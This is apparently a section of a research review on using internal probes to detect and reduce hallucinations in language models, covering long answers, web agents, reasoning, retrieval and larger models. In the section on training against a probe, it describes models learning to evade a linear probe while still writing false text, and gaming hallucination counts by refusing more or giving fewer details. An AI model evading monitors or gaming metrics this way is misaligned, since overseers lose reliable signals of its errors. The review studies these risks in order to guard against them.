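The evidence supports a detector for short factual answers more than a general detector of hallucination. It is still uncertain whether its limits come from the subject or the format of the questions, but researchers could find out by asking the same questions in two formats. They would remove the options from the school-science questions and add options to the trivia questions, then train and test classifiers on all four sets. If the classifiers transfer between subjects but not between formats, the six-domain result mostly reflects format. If they fail to transfer between subjects even when every answer is free text, the case for domain-specific neurons becomes much stronger.

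## Carrying results over to long answers, agents and larger models

Most tests of these explanations use short trivia questions and open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. But people also ask language models to write biographies and legal summaries, operate websites and search for documents. Outside researchers also can't inspect many of the largest models. An explanation based on questions like "Who was his father?" may not apply to these tasks or models, and some of the methods for testing it may not work on them either.

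### Labelling a long answer

A 400-word biography may contain forty checkable details, most of them correct, so one label for the whole answer gives researchers little information. They can instead label each claim, using a program that rewrites the text as separate statements, such as "She was born in Leeds", and checks each one. This can catch any kind of factual error, but the rewritten statements no longer line up with particular tokens, so it's unclear which activations should get the label.

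The other option is to label spans, which are stretches of the original text such as a name or a date, and give every token the label of its span. This method works poorly for false relations between real things. For example, if a model writes that Marie Curie married Albert Einstein, both names are real and the error is in the relation between them.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) chose spans to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing. They took 2,280 prompts from the existing LongFact set and wrote about ten times as many new ones about specialist topics, famous people, court cases and published sources. In each prompt they asked for as many specific details as possible, which probably produced more hallucinations than ordinary use would.

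Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, picked out the spans and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Obeso and colleagues counted spans with either of the last two labels as hallucinated, so a real but obscure person whom the search missed was counted the same way as an invented one.

They checked the labels in two ways. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. They also planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and the labeller found 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details.

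If the labeller made random errors at those rates, even a perfect detector could score an AUROC of at most about 0.82 under the formula for labelling errors, whatever the share of false details. But the best probes scored about 0.90 on long answers. Either the labeller makes fewer mistakes on real answers than on planted errors, or the probes have learned to predict some of its mistakes, for instance by responding to obscurity. Comparing the probes' scores with human labels for a few hundred spans would help show which explanation is right.

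### Detecting inventions as the model writes

The linear probe gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated span:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the network, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A span's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A second version adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices inserted into the model's layers. The adapters improve detection but also change the network that the probe reads, so the linear version is more informative about the original model.

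The table gives AUROCs for the two main models. The uncertainty column uses whichever of perplexity, next-token entropy and semantic entropy performed best in each case. The probes were not trained on HealthBench, which contains medical prompts, or on MATH, which contains mathematics problems.

| Model and test set | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongFact | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
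| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, HealthBench | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On long answers, a linear probe clearly worked better than output entropy for both models, even though entropy had worked better for the smaller model on trivia.

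In Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes transferred better from long answers to short trivia answers than in the other direction. Probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of trivia-trained probes on trivia. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and more trivia didn't close the gap. Results from trivia are therefore a poor guide to long answers, even with the same method and model.

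The MATH results need a further control for solution length. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and a longer solution has more chances to produce a high score. If every token had a 0.1% chance of passing some threshold at random, a 300-token solution would pass it 26% of the time and a 900-token solution 59% of the time. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, the probe would appear to detect errors for that reason alone. Reporting the AUROC of solution length as a predictor of errors would show how much this matters.

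The probes also worked nearly as well on other models' answers as on their own model's, with AUROCs usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of each other. So, like the probes on observer models, they seem to rely mostly on the text.

Even the best probes aren't reliable enough for general use. At a threshold that flags 10% of supported details, they catch about 70% of hallucinated ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucination by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

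### When one error leads to others

Each word a model generates depends on the words it has already generated. If it invents a court case in the second sentence, it may go on to invent a judge, a date and a ruling. Failed recall might explain the case's name, while the later details could come from the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently. Twenty false details in one answer may therefore result from one mistake, so researchers should treat each answer, rather than each detail, as one observation when they calculate margins of error.

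*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes the related argument that hallucination in written-out reasoning is an internal state that develops over many steps, not a series of separate errors. If that's right, a probe's high score at step eight might mostly reflect what went wrong at step two.

Researchers could test whether the first false detail in an answer leads to later ones by stopping the answer just before that detail, inserting the correct detail and letting the model continue. If the rest of the answer then contains an average of two false details instead of eight, six of the eight depended on the first. Comparing activations in the two continuations would be harder because the texts soon diverge.

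### An agent that chooses buttons that don't exist

Agents are language models that act repeatedly and see the result of each action before choosing the next. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates live websites. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received a task, a simplified version of the page and a list of available actions, from which it had to choose one. An action counted as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were hallucinated.

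In one example, the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The model tried to type into a search box that wasn't among the available actions, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link. This example fits the most common pattern, in which the model chose an action like "Search" or "Find" that suited its goal but not the page. When Aghzal and colleagues applied the logit lens, such words appeared in the later layers before the model wrote them.

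The definition makes labelling easy, but it also covers copying errors. Some page elements have long technical names, and getting one character wrong is a different mistake from naming a search box that isn't on the page. Separating the two would be a useful first step for any explanation.

Aghzal and colleagues found that a linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted hallucinated actions with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. They kept each episode entirely within the training, development or test set, but after the first step, the prompt contains up to three previous actions with a verdict on each. If the model tends to repeat failed actions, a rule that flags any step after a failure might do well too. They report no text-only baseline that would test this. Probes placed just before the model named a page element did even better, starting from the earliest layer.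 By then the model had written a sentence about its plan, so the text may have revealed the error.

**Steering.** Pushing layer 17 activations towards the valid side of the probe just before the model named an element turned 85% of hallucinated actions into valid ones and 7% of valid actions into hallucinated ones. The model hallucinates about 33 of every 100 actions, and steering would reduce that to 9 or 10. The percentages match 35 of 41 hallucinated actions and 9 of 129 valid ones, so the sample was small. Doubling the steering strength fixed no hallucinated actions and broke 97% of the valid ones.

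An action counted as "fixed" if it was on the list, so the agent may still have clicked an irrelevant link. Aghzal and colleagues don't report whether steering helped the agent complete more tasks, and they don't compare the probe's direction with random directions of the same length.

They then changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list, keeping the tasks and page elements the same. The probe's AUROC dropped considerably, and the same steering fixed 58% of hallucinated actions, down from 85%. The direction therefore depends partly on the prompt's format.

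The action list is a kind of supplied document, so Aghzal and colleagues tried the remedy Sun and colleagues had proposed for models that ignore supplied documents, which is to strengthen attention heads and weaken feed-forward layers. They tested dozens of combinations. The best one fixed 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones, a net gain of about one action in 100.

Disturbing single components made the model produce false actions, but many were nonsense strings, whereas its natural errors were well-formed phrases such as "Search make, model, or keyword". An intervention that causes a different kind of error provides little evidence about the original error.

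**Finding the relevant input.** In cases where the model wrote "Search", Aghzal and colleagues added noise to one part of the prompt at a time. Noise in the action list reduced the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 for noise in the task description. The list is presumably much longer than the description, so a fair comparison would require adding noise to an equal number of tokens elsewhere.

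They then restored the original activations one position and layer at a time. The largest recovery, 0.36, came from layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers. This doesn't locate the computation, because restoring the last layer at the position where the model writes its next token brings back the original output almost by definition. In about half of the valid steps, the model could also recover its choice from earlier actions in the prompt when the list was corrupted.

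Activation patching needs matched pairs of similar prompts with different outcomes. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the chosen action from the list, the model hallucinated in only 38% of cases, and at the next step the two runs chose the same action only 28% of the time. They conclude that standard patching doesn't suit agents. That seems right for whole episodes, but those 38% of cases could supply matched pairs for studying a single decision, since the pages are identical until the first action.

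The study also applied a ready-made sparse autoencoder to layer 27. The ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The study found a signal that predicts and influences the agent's errors, but couldn't explain why some action lists lead the model to hallucinate a search box and others don't.

### Written-out reasoning and search

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help them recall facts. However, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that asking for step-by-step reasoning can also change a model's internal states in ways that make existing detectors less effective. The effect isn't limited to errors carried over from earlier steps.

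One possible reason is that the final answer often repeats something the model has already written. If the model guesses "15 June" midway through its reasoning, it may be uncertain then but almost certain when it copies the date into the final answer. A detector should therefore also check where the date first appears.

Search changes what it means for a model not to know something. WACK and similar procedures test whether a model can answer from its weights alone. Once a program adds documents to the prompt, a model can answer correctly about a person who never appeared in its training data. Researchers need to record separately whether the model can answer without the documents and whether the documents contain the answer:

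| Can the model answer alone? | Do the documents contain the answer? | What a false answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It failed to use either source, or the two conflicted |
| Yes | No | The documents distracted it from a fact it had stored |
| No | Yes | It failed to find or copy the answer |
| No | No | It answered when it should have declined |

Asking about an invented person described in a document also tests the account based on recognised names. Her name is unfamiliar, but the model should give her birthday if the document states it. If a feature for unfamiliar names still makes the model refuse, the feature responds to the name alone. If the model stops refusing while the feature stays active, something else must signal that the answer is available.

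### Larger models

Obeso and colleagues compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The linear probe's AUROC on LongFact was nearly the same for both, but the best uncertainty measure's AUROC on trivia fell from 0.94 for the smaller model to 0.84 for the larger one. Explanations based on visible uncertainty may therefore apply less well to larger models, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Across Obeso and colleagues' five models, every probe also did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. They suggest that a smaller model may lack the knowledge to recognise a larger model's correct statements.

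Obeso and colleagues studied models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Aghzal and colleagues used a model with 7 billion. Applying either result to a leading commercial model is an extrapolation. Lindsey and colleagues studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only people with access to its weights can repeat their interventions.

Outsiders can still test predictions about a closed model's output, such as the one about the changed hint in the cosine problem. A company could make its other claims easier to check by letting outsiders choose a set of questions, then publishing a prediction for each, based on the model's activations, before releasing the answers.

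### Training a model against a probe

If a probe can detect hallucinations, a developer can also use it to train the model to hallucinate less. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this with Gemma-3-12B in *Features as Rewards* (2026).

While the model wrote long answers, one probe located checkable details and another estimated whether each was false. Each flagged detail triggered a separate prompt for the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, used those scores as part of the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for training the probes. Rewarding the model with probes was about 90 times cheaper than querying Gemini each time.

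The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model inventing less before any corrections. Another 13 came from repairing flagged details, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model hallucinated roughly 31% less than it did on its own.

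The 35 points suggest that earlier text strongly affects later errors. But the benefit might come either from removing a false detail the model would have built on, or from the model becoming more cautious once it could see its own corrections.

After such training, the probe needs to be tested again, even if the model hasn't learned to evade it. Suppose a model produces 300 false details and the probe detects 210 of them. If training eliminates exactly those 210, the probe will miss all 90 that remain, even though the way the model represents false details may not have changed.

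A model may also learn to avoid detection by the probe while still producing false text. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which standard linear probes were vulnerable to this during reinforcement learning, while two other designs resisted it. The risk seems to depend on how training uses the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a more reassuring result, in which a probe stayed largely reliable when training used its score but didn't pass gradients through it. Gradients indicate how to adjust each weight to improve the score, so passing them through the probe lets training directly change the activations the probe reads. It's unclear how far either result applies to hallucination.

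Prasad and colleagues added another safeguard by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could change the copy's activations only by changing what it wrote. It could still learn to write phrases that the probes wrongly score as good corrections.

*Honesty Is a Race* also cites a study in which reinforcement learning rotated a probe's direction, but a newly fitted probe was as accurate as the original had been. A test should therefore run both the old probe and a new one on answers from the model after training. People or a search-equipped judge should label those answers without seeing the probes' scores. If only the new probe works, the information is still present but in a different direction. If neither works, the information may have disappeared, or the remaining errors may be harder to detect. The test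 should also count refusals and checkable details, because a model can reduce hallucinations by refusing more often or giving fewer details.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that fully understanding a model might let researchers predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs, but describes detecting failures on those inputs as a significant challenge.

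In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a mechanism helps with such predictions. In one task, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two amounts. They first located the part of the activations that carries the result of the comparison, by checking that swapping it between prompts changed the answer as expected. They then used a method called counterfactual simulation to predict whether the model had answered a new prompt correctly.

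In the simplest case, researchers copy the located activations from the new prompt into k prompts that the model has already answered correctly, and calculate

score = (copies that produce the expected answer) / k

If the model said "yes" to the new prompt because it compared the prices, the copied activations should produce "yes" elsewhere too. They often won't if something else in the prompt led to the "yes", so a low score predicts an error.

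The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after changes that reduced its accuracy. RAVEL is a set of factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The confidence column uses the best version of the model's output probabilities for each row.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
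| RAVEL, another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The ordinary probe scored 0.96 on prices in the original format, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. The ranking reversed when the currency format changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten such tests.

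The RAVEL results are the most relevant to hallucination because the errors are wrong answers to factual questions. But the method requires researchers to have already located the mechanism, and Huang and colleagues found that it helped less where they understood the mechanism only partly. On ordinary MMLU questions, the method did slightly worse than confidence. Nobody has yet located the mechanism of fabrication well enough to make the method easy to apply.

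A signal can predict a behaviour that it works against. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training data. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires proper nesting. The rules give different answers for strings such as "())(", and some models followed the first rule on these strings while others followed the second.

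Some models had attention heads that tracked where the nesting broke down. Finding these heads on familiar strings predicted that a model would apply the nesting rule to the unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of tracking head became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected, but models with another type became better at it. The second type of head therefore interfered with applying the rule, even though its presence predicted that a model would apply it.

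The same edit reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Testing an intervention only on familiar questions can therefore miss a component that matters for other questions. These were tiny models trained on an artificial task, so the result shows that this can happen but not how common it is in large models.

Huang and colleagues predicted whether one model would answer particular questions correctly, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models would follow. Their results are compatible, because causal signals may be more dependable on new data, but signals that don't cause the behaviour can also give useful predictions.

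Simple baselines matter here too. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a competition to predict whether a model that solves a mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. In a preliminary test with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were wide, at about 8 and 10 points respectively.

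To test an explanation of fabrication, researchers could record the model's recognition features on short questions about 500 invented people, then publish a prediction of which people the model will describe as real when asked for a biography. They should compare this with a prediction based only on how the model answered the short questions. If the model mostly declines to write about the same people it refused to discuss in the short questions, the features are useful only if they predict the exceptions.
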